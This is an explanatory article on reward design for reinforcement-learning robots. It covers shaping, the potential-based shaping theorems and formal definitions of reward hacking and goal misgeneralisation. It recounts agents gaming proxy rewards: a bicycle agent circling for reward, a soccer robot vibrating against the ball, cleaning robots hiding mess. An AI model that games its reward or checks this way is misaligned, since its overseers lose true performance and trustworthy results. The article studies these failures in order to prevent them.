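# Writing reward functions for navigation and control: reward shaping, reward hacking and generalisation across environments

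## How a reward function tells a machine what to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The designer writes a rule, the reward function, that gives the reward as a number after every step, and over many thousands of attempts the program gradually learns behaviour that earns a higher total. Engineers train wheeled and legged robots, drones and simulated cars this way, mostly in simulation and then, if that goes well, on hardware. Nobody has to work out the right movements in advance, but the reward function has to express everything the designer wants, because a program that maximises it will do whatever earns the highest total, whether or not the designer intended it.

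Most of the difficulty appears even in a simple task, such as getting a wheeled robot across an office building to a given spot without hitting anything.

### States, actions and returns

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto describes learning as a loop over discrete time steps. At each step, the learning program (the agent) receives a description of its situation (the state) and takes an action. One step later, it receives a reward and a new state. Training changes the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

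Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, trained a robot almost identical to this one in simulation. The robot's state is 178 numbers: the two latest scans from a laser range-finder (lidar), the robot's position and speed, the goal's position, and a reference path that a planner computes in advance from the fixed walls. Its action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for forward acceleration and one for turning. Each attempt at the crossing is an episode, which ends when the robot reaches the goal, hits an obstacle, or uses up its 300 steps.

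The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)·r_T

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, T is the last step, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the agent tries to maximise the average return, called the expected return. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers a rule of thumb for choosing γ, which is that the agent takes account of roughly 1/(1−γ) steps ahead. At γ = 0.99 that is about 100 steps, and a bonus for reaching a goal 200 steps away is discounted to only 13% of its full value at the start of the episode. At γ = 0.999 it is discounted to 82%. The discount factor is therefore part of the instruction to the agent, although designers seldom think of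 it that way.

The rule for ending an episode also affects which behaviour earns the most reward, because termination cuts off all later rewards. Suppose the robot loses half a point per step on average for imperfect driving. A careful crossing of 200 steps then loses 100 points, undiscounted, while driving into the nearest wall at step five loses only 2.5. Unless the goal bonus is very large, crashing at once is the better policy. Freitag and colleagues scaled their per-step rewards from −1 to 1, rather than from −1 to 0, for this reason.

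### From the true objective to a weighted sum

The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not it is written down. The reward function used in training stands in for that objective and is called a proxy reward. The method rests on the reward hypothesis, the assumption that maximising a reward signal can capture any goal or purpose. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count this hypothesis among the field's dogmas. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, note that standard reward functions, which depend only on the current step, cannot express certain tasks. A plausible example is "Come back by the way you went", unless the designer adds the outward route to the state. In practice, though, problems arise even with tasks that a standard reward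 function can express, such as crossing a building.

The simplest proxy gives a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the goal and 0 at every other step. Such a reward is called sparse because it comes only with outcomes. It is hard to misread, but it gives an untrained robot almost nothing to learn from. The robot moves more or less at random at first, so it rarely reaches a goal on the other side of a building, and if every attempt scores zero, the scores can't show which attempts were better. A dense reward gives graded feedback at most steps. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) presents both kinds of reward for the same simulated machines. In one task, a humanoid robot must stand up. The sparse reward is 1 once the robot's centre of mass rises above 0.5 units, while the dense reward is the height itself, so the robot is also rewarded for getting halfway up.

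Designers usually arrive at a dense reward one complaint at a time. They add a payment for progress towards the goal, so that early fumbling yields some information. The robot then arrives but jerks about, which wears out the motors, and they add a penalty for abrupt motion. It cuts corners a few centimetres from walls and people, so they add a charge for low clearance. It still clips things now and then, and in goes a penalty for collisions. The result is a weighted sum:

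R = w₁·goal + w₂·progress − w₃·jerkiness − w₄·closeness − w₅·collision

The "goal" and "collision" terms equal 1 at the step where the event happens and 0 otherwise. The other terms are recalculated at every step. The designer sets the weights w₁ to w₅, usually by hand.

Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, publish a complete example for a robot that moves among pedestrians, which they later ran on two real machines. The robot receives 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.5 for hitting a person or 0.05 for hitting an obstacle. It also receives a penalty for coming within 0.2 metres of a person, which grows as the gap closes. Progress towards the goal has a weight of 0.03, and a penalty for fast turning has a weight of 0.0075. These numbers imply value judgements, such as that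 hitting a person is ten times as bad as hitting an obstacle. The closeness penalty reaches 0.025 per quarter-second step at the point of touching, so almost brushing against someone for five seconds carries the same penalty as running into them. These trade-offs may be sensible, but few designers would have stated them that way if asked what they wanted.

Other groups set very different rewards and penalties. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025) gives 2,000 for reaching the goal and subtracts 200 for a collision, and both events end the episode. *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also subtracts 200 for a collision, but its tracking reward is at most 50, because safety is meant to override everything else. *SEA-Nav* (2026), on a four-legged robot, subtracts 100 when an episode terminates and 5 when the robot gets stuck,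 and gives a weight of 15 each to moving towards the goal and to keeping clear of obstacles. The hand-written reward in *HALO* (2025) penalises nearness to obstacles, with a smaller weight than it gives to smoothness, and has no separate collision term. Freitag and colleagues dropped the collision penalty because in their tests it mainly discouraged exploration. These figures are not strictly comparable, since a robot may collect some rewards once and others at every step. Even so, the designers' views on collisions probably differ less than their figures do.

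The main practical dispute is whether the extra terms belong in the reward at all. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) agree with the standard textbooks that a reward function should "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." A reward for progress is a hint about method, and practitioners call adding such hints reward shaping. A hint can be wrong in places. For example, the robot may have to move away from the goal to get around a wall, and a reward for closing the distance then discourages it from taking the only route. The argument for adding hints is that people have to train the robot somehow. Van Der Meer and colleagues describe learning directly from sparse rewards as notoriously inefficient, and even with a progress term they first had the robot imitate an existing planner. One kind of hint, potential-based shaping, provably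 leaves the best policy unchanged, but much of what designers add is not of that kind.

### Reward hacking and two failures that resemble it

Reward hacking means gaining more proxy reward through behaviour that is worse by the true objective. People had noticed instances for decades, but the paper that made it a research problem was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. Reward it for seeing no mess and it may shut its eyes; reward it for each mess it cleans up and it may make more. Amodei and colleagues argued that such cases are more than lapses by careless designers, because they spring from general causes, and they listed six:

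- The agent can check its goal only through imperfect sensors. A navigating robot that pays only for the collisions its lidar registers loses nothing by hitting a glass door.
- Complicated systems contain more bugs for a learner to find.
- Some rewards depend on abstract concepts, which a learned model may judge wrongly.
- A measure that goes along with success in ordinary conditions can come apart from it under strong optimisation (Goodhart's law). Use of bleach tracks cleaning until bleach earns the reward, after which pouring it down the drain works just as well.
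- Some measures feed on themselves, as when popular advertisements get larger type and so become more popular.
- The reward is computed somewhere physical, and a capable enough agent could tamper with the device.

They acknowledged that in simple systems a designer can often find and fix the fault during development. They also treated "negative side effects", such as knocking over a vase that the reward function leaves out, as a separate problem. Under the definition above, a robot that breaks the vase to save time is also hacking its reward, because it gains reward by doing something its designer would consider worse. Theorists have since defined reward hacking precisely enough to prove results about it.

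A robot can misbehave because it is hacking its reward or because it has failed to learn. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching its goal and loses 0.1 points for the energy used in each step. If the goal is 200 steps away, crossing returns −10 and standing still returns 0, so a robot that stands still has found the best policy for a bad reward. If the energy penalty is cut to 0.01, crossing returns 8 and the reward function ranks the two behaviours correctly. A robot that has never reached the goal may still settle into standing still, but it has then failed to learn, because it has experienced only the penalties for moving. The two robots look identical on video, and Freitag and colleagues call both cases "reward hacking", as is common in robotics. However, the first robot needs a different reward, while the second needs better exploration or more informative feedback.

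The paper's results include a mild case that fits the stricter definition better. With one standard learning algorithm, robots that trained on the full weighted sum from the start earned slightly more reward on average than robots that learned the crossing first, but did not reach the goal more often. They earned the extra reward by accelerating less and taking longer over each episode. Each setting had only three training runs, so this is little more than an illustration.

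Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward function is correct but the agent learns a different goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so the agents could have learned either goal. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. An office robot trained only with goals at the far end of a corridor could fail in the same way in a building with a different layout.

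*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from a loss of skill. The agent in the paper had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that always took a wrong order, it kept following and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe that reward. When the experimenters instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. Getting stuck did less harm to the score, since an idle or random agent would usually have scored 0 or 1, while competently following the wrong partner took the score far below zero.

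A designer can tell these cases apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward function as written. If the score is high, the reward function is at fault. If the score is low, skilful movement towards the wrong place suggests goal misgeneralisation, while blundering or sitting still suggests a failure of learning. The check matters most in a new environment, where a robot may fail because it learned the wrong goal or because the reward function no longer fits. For example, a penalty for moving close to walls may work in wide corridors but exceed the reward for reaching the goal whenever the robot passes through a narrow doorway.

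### Three difficulties and the evidence on them

Specifying even one task is hard because the true objective has so many parts. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everybody outside the car. Stakeholders weigh these differently, and Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward function matches stakeholders' interests. Five years later, *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still describes reward design as largely restricted to experts. It proposes a more orderly procedure in which designers list the objectives, choose measurable outcomes that stand for them, and then fit the weights to people's stated preferences.

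A reward must also work in environments other than the one in which its designer tuned it. Buildings differ in door width and crowd density, and Knox and colleagues point out that even the true objective of driving varies with local values and driving culture, so one reward function may not work everywhere.

The agent must also be able to learn from the reward function. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the quality of the learning signal as a basic limit on what reinforcement learning achieves in practice. In the office-robot experiment, Freitag and colleagues raised the average success rate from 52.4% to 65.8% without changing the final reward function. They first trained the robots on progress and the goal bonus alone, then phased in the terms for speed, smoothness and path-keeping. Making a reward easier to learn from can worsen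 the other two difficulties, because it usually means adding terms, and each added term could be wrong in the training building or in a new one.

Different kinds of evidence on these difficulties support different conclusions. A theorem covers every environment that meets its assumptions, but trained robots often do not meet them, because many theorems concern the best possible policy, which training rarely finds. A report of a single training run proves that a failure can happen and often shows how it happens, but not how common it is, and people are more likely to write up amusing failures. Audits of published reward functions and studies that observe people writing them show how common a flaw is in the sample, but much less about the harm it does once a robot has trained on it. Controlled experiments change one thing at a time, such as the size of a penalty or the amount of training, so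 they can establish causes, at least within the few simulated worlds that researchers can run. Tests of automated reward design compare rewards from language models or human feedback with those that experts wrote, but the results are only as good as the benchmark's measure of success, which is itself a proxy.

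## Theory: when extra rewards leave the goal unchanged

Researchers learned early that a sensible-looking extra reward can change what a program learns to do. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), a program learned to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The first experiments rewarded driving towards the goal but did not penalise driving away from it. The program learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and no penalty on the rest. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes the original passage, which is useful because later retellings have changed the details, usually by making the circles small.

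The second case is a soccer robot that received a reward for touching the ball. As *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) retells it, the robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it repeatedly. The story comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), in which Ng, Harada and Russell also explained that in both cases the agent had found a loop of states it could repeat for a net gain in reward.

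### A loop that pays

A corridor of square cells is enough to reproduce the problem. A robot stands two cells from a goal that is worth 5 points and ends the episode. As a hint, the designer adds 1 point for every step that brings the robot nearer, with no charge for a step back. Going straight to the goal earns 1 point on the first step and 1 + 5 on the second. Stepping forward and back forever earns 1 point on every other step. The two returns are:

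going straight: 1 + 6γ

back and forth: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.9, going straight to the goal returns 6.4 and stepping back and forth between two cells returns 5.26, so a robot that maximises its return goes to the goal. At γ = 0.99, the returns are 6.94 and 50.25, so the best policy is to step back and forth forever. With the same reward function, the best policy changes at about γ = 0.92.

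This is awkward in practice because a distant goal adds little to the return unless γ is close to 1, and raising γ also makes every loop more valuable. The designer could raise the goal bonus, but in this corridor it would have to exceed about 49 at γ = 0.99 and about 499 at γ = 0.999. A better repair is to penalise steps back, and the theory gives the exact penalty.

### Paying for the change in a score

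Ng and colleagues proposed that the designer give every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. The shaping reward for moving from s to the next state s′ is then the discounted change in the score:

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In potential-based shaping, the agent trains on the sum of the original reward R and an extra reward F. This is like paying a hiker for each metre climbed and charging the same for each metre descended, so that walking in circles makes no profit.

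The theorem is that any policy that is best under R + F is also best under R, and the other way round, whatever function of the state the designer picks for Φ. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof that needs only addition. If an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

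The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂), which the third takes away, and so on down the line. The sum collapses like a telescope, and only the two ends remain:

γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first of these terms goes to zero if the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends in a terminal state, the designer sets that state's potential to zero, so the term is zero as well. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. The robot can't influence its starting point, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Klassen points out that this also preserves near-optimal policies, since a policy that is slightly worse than the best under the shaped reward is worse by the same amount under the original one.

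In the corridor, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal, so Φ is −2 at the start, −1 one cell nearer and 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.99, the first step forward earns 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01 and the second earns 1, for a discounted total of 2.0. A robot that shuttles between the first two cells earns 1.01 for each step forward and loses 0.98 for each step back. Each round trip leaves a small net gain, and over an infinite future the discounted gains also total 2.0. Standing still earns 0.02 per step, which has the same discounted total, and a robot that ends the episode by driving into a wall on its first step receives 2.0 at once.

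| Behaviour at γ = 0.99 | Return with +1 per step nearer | Shaping from the potential | Goal reward, discounted | Return with potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 6.94 | 2.0 | 4.95 | 6.95 |
| Back and forth forever | 50.25 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Standing still forever | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Into a wall at once, ending the episode | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Only the goal now separates the four behaviours, as it did before the designer added any hints.

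### Why no other form is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For every shaping reward that is not potential-based, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy. Potential-based shaping is therefore the only kind of added reward that is certain to preserve the best policy when the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, meaning the rules by which actions lead to new states. The +1 for each step nearer is not potential-based, but it still leaves the best policy unchanged in the corridor at γ = 0.9.

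The original proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about the environment, so any action might carry the robot from any cell to any other. Designers usually know more than that, but Jenner and colleagues showed that partial knowledge mostly doesn't make other extra rewards safe. They describe this knowledge as a list of the transitions that might be possible, such as moves between neighbouring cells of a grid whose walls are unknown. Their result requires that wherever two different states could come next, separate actions could lead to each. Under that condition, potential-based shaping with a bounded Φ is still the only addition that always preserves the best policies.

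"Always" here covers every original reward function as well as every environment on the list. Even with a complete map of the corridor, the size of the original reward matters. At γ = 0.9 the hint is harmless if the goal is worth 5, but if the goal is worth 3, going straight returns 4.6 and shuttling still returns 5.26. To use a hint of another form safely, a designer therefore has to know both the environment and the size of the true reward, and compare the returns. That may be feasible for one corridor, but it is much less so for a reward meant for buildings that nobody has mapped yet. Even within the single domain of driving, Knox and colleagues found near-universal flaws in published rewards, including unsafe shaping.

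### A potential is a first guess

If shaping leaves the best policy alone, it is fair to ask what it does at all. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gave an exact answer for one large family of learning methods. These methods keep a table of Q-values, in which Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step, the learner nudges the estimate towards what it has just seen:

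Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, α is a small learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state.

Wiewiora compared two learners. One starts from a table Q₀ and receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping rewards but starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Suppose both go through the same experiences and have so far changed their tables by the same amounts. In the next update, the shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's bracket. The second learner's bracket contains the same extra terms because its estimates started higher by Φ(s′) at s′ and by Φ(s) at s. The brackets are equal, so the tables again change by equal amounts, and by induction they always do.

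The two tables therefore differ by Φ(s) throughout training. This offset is the same for every action in a given state, so it doesn't change the differences between the actions' values. Nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on those differences, including always taking the highest-valued action and taking it except for an occasional random choice. Under any of these rules, the two learners behave identically.

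A potential is thus an initial estimate of how good each state is, which the agent gradually revises with experience. Potential-based shaping can therefore change how quickly the agent learns, but not what it would eventually learn. A good estimate saves the agent much of its early wandering, while a bad one can make learning impractically slow. Wiewiora notes that in tasks where the agent must find a goal, search time may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial estimates are below the true values. If the estimates are too high, search time in a deterministic environment grows only polynomially.

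Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can learn poorly even with an ideal potential if its initial value estimates are badly chosen. Their agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid, and they used the true value of each state as its potential, which is the best information a potential can carry. The best action in each state then earns a shaped reward of exactly zero, and every other action earns less. When the agent's estimates all started at 1 or at −1, it failed to settle on the shortest route within 100,000 training steps. If the estimates start too high, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all, perhaps several times. If they start too low, the first action it tries turns out better than estimated, so the agent keeps repeating it. Starting at zero worked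 quickly, though performance took a while to stabilise, and starting 0.01 away from zero removed that delay.

The same trouble affects minus the distance to the goal, the potential that most people would choose for a navigating robot. With γ = 0.99 and the robot 200 cells from its goal, a step towards the goal earns 2.99, standing still earns 2.0, and a step away earns 1.01. The step towards the goal is still the best of the three, by the same margin as at any other distance. But if a learner's estimates start at zero, all three rewards exceed them, and it may keep whichever action it tried first. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous potential produces some shaping rewards with the wrong sign.

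Müller and Kudenko recommend adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, which expresses no new preference and, by the theorem, doesn't change which policies are best. In the long corridor, adding 100 gives steps forward a positive reward and steps back a negative one everywhere from 2 to 198 cells out. But the terminal state must keep a potential of zero, so the final step into the goal now carries a shaping reward of −99, while the reward for reaching the goal is 5. The shaping rewards still add up to the same total over the episode for every policy, but the robot receives what looks like a large penalty when it first reaches its goal. Müller and Kudenko acknowledge this drawback and consider their method less suitable for tasks in which the agent must learn to reach a particular terminal state, which include most navigation tasks.

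Where the ending matters less, the constant can determine whether shaping helps. Müller and Kudenko tested this with neural networks on two standard problems, with ten training runs for each setting. In one, a car in a valley has to swing back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out, and loses 1 point per step until it does. The potential was the car's speed. Only two of the constants they tried produced agents that solved the task reliably, and the better one cancelled the loss per step. In the other problem, balancing a pole on a cart, performance was close to zero when the constant had the wrong sign, while all the other constants beat training without shaping. Wiewiora's proof covers only tables, and a neural network's estimates for unvisited states can shift at any time, but the results suggest that the initial estimates matter for neural networks too.

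Collisions raise a similar problem. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyses a navigation task in which stepping into lava ends the episode. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled so that it starts at −1. Halfway to the goal, a step forward earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12, while a step into the lava earns 0.5, because death resets the potential to zero, as the theorem requires. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the true reward distinguishes the two outcomes. But an agent that has not yet found the goal has had no chance to learn this difference, and the largest reward it has received may be the one for dying.

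### Where the guarantee stops

The telescoping proof leaves a term γ^T·Φ(s_T) at the end of the episode, which many implementations don't account for. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a small counterexample. From a state with potential 0, the agent can take either of two exits, each of which ends the episode. One gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the exit with no reward at any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but that only moves the problem to the states just before the exits. Setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends does fix it. If the robot passes through the same state in the middle of another episode, the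 state keeps its ordinary potential.

Time limits count as endings too. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that practical algorithms must stop each attempt somewhere, and that where the robot is at that moment depends on its policy. Shaping can then favour policies that finish in high-potential places. This effect shrinks as episodes get longer. In the lava task, where the limit is 324 steps, the leftover term at γ = 0.99 is at most 4% of the largest potential. With a limit of 50 steps it would be 61%. Setting the potential to zero at the time limit restores the guarantee, but when potentials are negative it also gives the robot a sudden reward for running out of time. In one of Müller and Kudenko's grid-world experiments, some agents got stuck returning to the spot where an earlier episode had timed out.

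The designer also has to choose Φ. The ideal choice is the true value of each state, but a designer who knew those values would not need to train the agent. Ng and colleagues recommend approximating them from distances or subgoals. In one of their test problems, a robot on a grid loses 1 point per step and moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimate the value of a cell as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. In another, the robot must collect numbered flags in order, and Φ rises with each flag collected.

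For a robot in an office building, straight-line distance is easy to compute but ignores walls. The length of the shortest open path accounts for walls but requires a map. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) instead uses a model to estimate from images how close a state is to the goal. Potential-based shaping suits such unreliable estimates fairly well, since errors in them may slow training but don't change the task.

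Some advice can't be expressed as a potential, because it concerns what the robot does and a potential scores only where the robot is. Later researchers extended potentials to pairs of states and actions, but that doesn't fully solve the problem. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, give the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and scores it 1 in both. If that action leads from the first state to the second and the agent takes it again there, the change in score is zero, so the agent gets no encouragement. The same would happen to the advice "keep to the right in corridors" at nearly every step.

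Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to translate arbitrary advice into a potential that the agent learns during training. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, using advice that rewarded every move right or down. An agent that received the advice as a plain bonus learned to collect the bonus instead of reaching the goal, as the bicycle agent had, and got worse as training went on. An agent that received it as a learned potential learned faster than one with no advice. They believed they had also proved that the translation never changes the best policy.

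Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, traced the error to the proof's correction, which uses the potential from the start of training when it should use the current one. They built a grid of four cells and an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal. The translated advice kept the agent from ever settling on the best route, even with extra exploration. With the proof repaired, bad advice no longer did lasting harm, but good advice slowed learning. They instead left the reward function alone and let the advice influence the agent's choice of actions, with a weight that fades to zero. Their agent learned faster with good advice and recovered from bad advice. However, they set the speed of fading to suit the quality of the advice, which a designer wouldn't normally know beforehand. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving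 Reward Shaping* (2025) describes several newer methods for converting a bonus into a form that preserves the best policy, each with its own assumptions.

### A test on a running humanoid

Most early experiments on potential-based shaping used grids or simple balancing problems. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested it on a simulated MIT Humanoid robot learning to run, which is closer to the machines engineers train today. They fixed the arms, leaving ten leg joints to control. The baseline reward function rewarded the robot for following commands for speed and turning rate, and penalised jerky motion, high torque, straining the joints and falling.

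Jeon and colleagues then chose three hints that are common in work on walking robots: keep the body upright, keep it at a height of 0.6 metres, and keep the legs symmetrical and pointing forwards. One group of robots trained on the baseline reward alone. A second group also received the hints as direct shaping, which rewards the robot at every step for being in the desired posture. A third group received the same hints as potentials, which reward the robot only for getting closer to that posture. Each group had ten training runs. They compared the groups on the baseline reward so that the hints could not inflate the scores.

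Potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally and raised the final score slightly. Its results varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946 at the end of training, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline alone. Without shaping, the robots tended to run with their legs turned inwards and often fell on fast turns, and both kinds of shaping corrected this.

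The larger difference appeared when Jeon and colleagues varied the weights. They took the hints one at a time and trained robots with weights from a tenth to ten times the tuned value. With direct shaping, a heavy weight made the robot pursue the hint and run worse. The reward for an upright body hurt performance the most, because a running body naturally sways and leans into turns. With potential-based shaping, performance changed far less across the whole range. For a designer who tunes weights by hand, this may be more useful than faster training, since the weights need less careful tuning.

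Jeon and colleagues found training unstable with the discount factor in the shaping term, so they dropped it there and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the agent still discounted its rewards at 0.99. They acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives an identity in which the simplified term equals proper potential-based shaping plus (1 − γ)·Φ(s′), a direct reward with one hundredth of the weight. The robots therefore also received a little direct shaping, which complicates the comparison. Even at ten times the tuned weight, this direct reward had no more weight than the smallest direct shaping of the same hint in the sweep, which probably explains why the theorem's prediction held so well without its assumptions.

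Jeon and colleagues recommend potential-based shaping wherever possible, but they observe that most successful robotics work uses direct shaping, and some recent papers still do. *FORGE* (2026), on agile humanoid walking, directly rewards holding the body near a chosen height and moving the hands along chosen paths. *FT-WBC* (2026), on legged robots with an arm, directly rewards lifting the feet and penalises letting them slip. These two examples don't show how common direct shaping is, but they suggest a reason for using it. Many of these terms describe behaviour the engineers want for its own sake, such as standing at a certain height or placing the feet cleanly, and not just because it might help the robot run. The guarantee that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged is then a drawback. In the humanoid experiment, robots trained with direct shaping held their bodies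 at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the 0.6 requested, while those trained with potential-based shaping ran at 0.639. If 0.6 metres was only a guess at what helps a robot run, the second result is better. If the robot has to fit under a beam, the first is better, and the height belongs in the true objective.

A second reason may be that potential-based rewards aren't reliably easier to train with. *MAPL* (2026) learns rewards for legged robots from preferences and adds potential differences to speed up training. Removing them clearly slowed learning and worsened final performance on four walking tasks. But adding the same differences to two competing methods often made training unstable or caused it to stop improving early. *MAPL* attributes this to poorly structured rewards in those methods, which is plausible but untested. For an engineer whose direct reward already works,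 a guarantee about the best policy may not be enough reason to switch, particularly as training seldom reaches that policy.

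## Theory: when a proxy reward can be trusted

Potential-based shaping is safe because it shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. Most proxy rewards instead leave out part of the true objective or give it the wrong weight. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when optimising such a proxy could make behaviour worse. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return never lowers the expected true return. The pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies, one with the higher proxy return and the other with the higher true return.

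Some proxies pass this test trivially. A constant reward never ranks one policy above another, so it can't rank them wrongly. A proxy that ranks all policies in the same order as the true objective also passes, and Skalse and colleagues call the two equivalent. Doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping gives an equivalent proxy. It is less obvious whether any other proxy is unhackable.

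Suppose a robot can cross a building by three routes. The true objective subtracts 1 point per minute and 10 points per near-miss with a person, while the proxy subtracts points only for time.

| Route | Minutes | Near-misses | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| B | 8 | 1 | −18 | −8 |
| C | 12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

If only A and C are open, the proxy and the true objective both rank A first, so the proxy is safe. Once B opens, the proxy ranks it first and the true objective ranks it last. The reward function hasn't changed, so whether a proxy is hackable depends on what the robot can do.

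### Return as a weighted sum of visits

A policy affects the return only through how often the robot takes each action in each state. Skalse and colleagues record this as visit counts. The count F(s, a) is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, where a visit t steps into the episode counts as γ^t of a visit. The expected return is

J = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

with the sum running over all states and actions. This is linear, meaning that one more visit to a given state and action always changes the return by the same amount. In the route example, without discounting, the only totals that matter are minutes and near-misses.

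A linear reward function sets fixed exchange rates between the quantities it measures. Suppose the true objective and a proxy both subtract 1 point per minute of travel, but the true objective subtracts 10 points per near-miss and the proxy subtracts 4. If the robot saves one minute per trip but has 0.2 more near-misses, it gains 0.2 points under the proxy and loses 1 under the true objective. Raising the proxy's penalty to 9 narrows the gap, but any change that adds between 0.1 and 0.111 near-misses per minute saved still raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Two linear reward functions agree on every possible trade-off only if all their exchange rates match.

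Two reward functions that disagree about a trade are hackable only if the robot can make that trade. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers sets of policies that contain an open set. Roughly, this means the robot can slightly adjust the action probabilities of some policy in the set, in any direction, without leaving the set. Skalse and colleagues show that these adjustments produce every small change in visit counts that the environment allows. If two reward functions point in different directions, one of these changes raises one return and lowers the other. So in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions that are unhackable on such a set must rank all its policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy in the set the same return.

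The theorem still applies when only good policies are considered, such as the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best return, however small the margin. It also applies to nearly deterministic policies, such as those that take one preferred action in each state at least 99% of the time. A designer therefore can't make a proxy unhackable by getting the weights almost right and training the robot well.

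### Short lists of policies and simplified rewards

The result is different if the robot can choose only from a finite list. With routes A, B and C, any proxy that subtracts 1 per minute and more than 4 per near-miss gives the correct order. If it subtracts exactly 4 per near-miss, B and C tie at −12 and A stays first. This proxy is unhackable but not equivalent to the true objective, because it no longer distinguishes B from C but doesn't reverse the order of any two routes. Skalse and colleagues call it a simplification.

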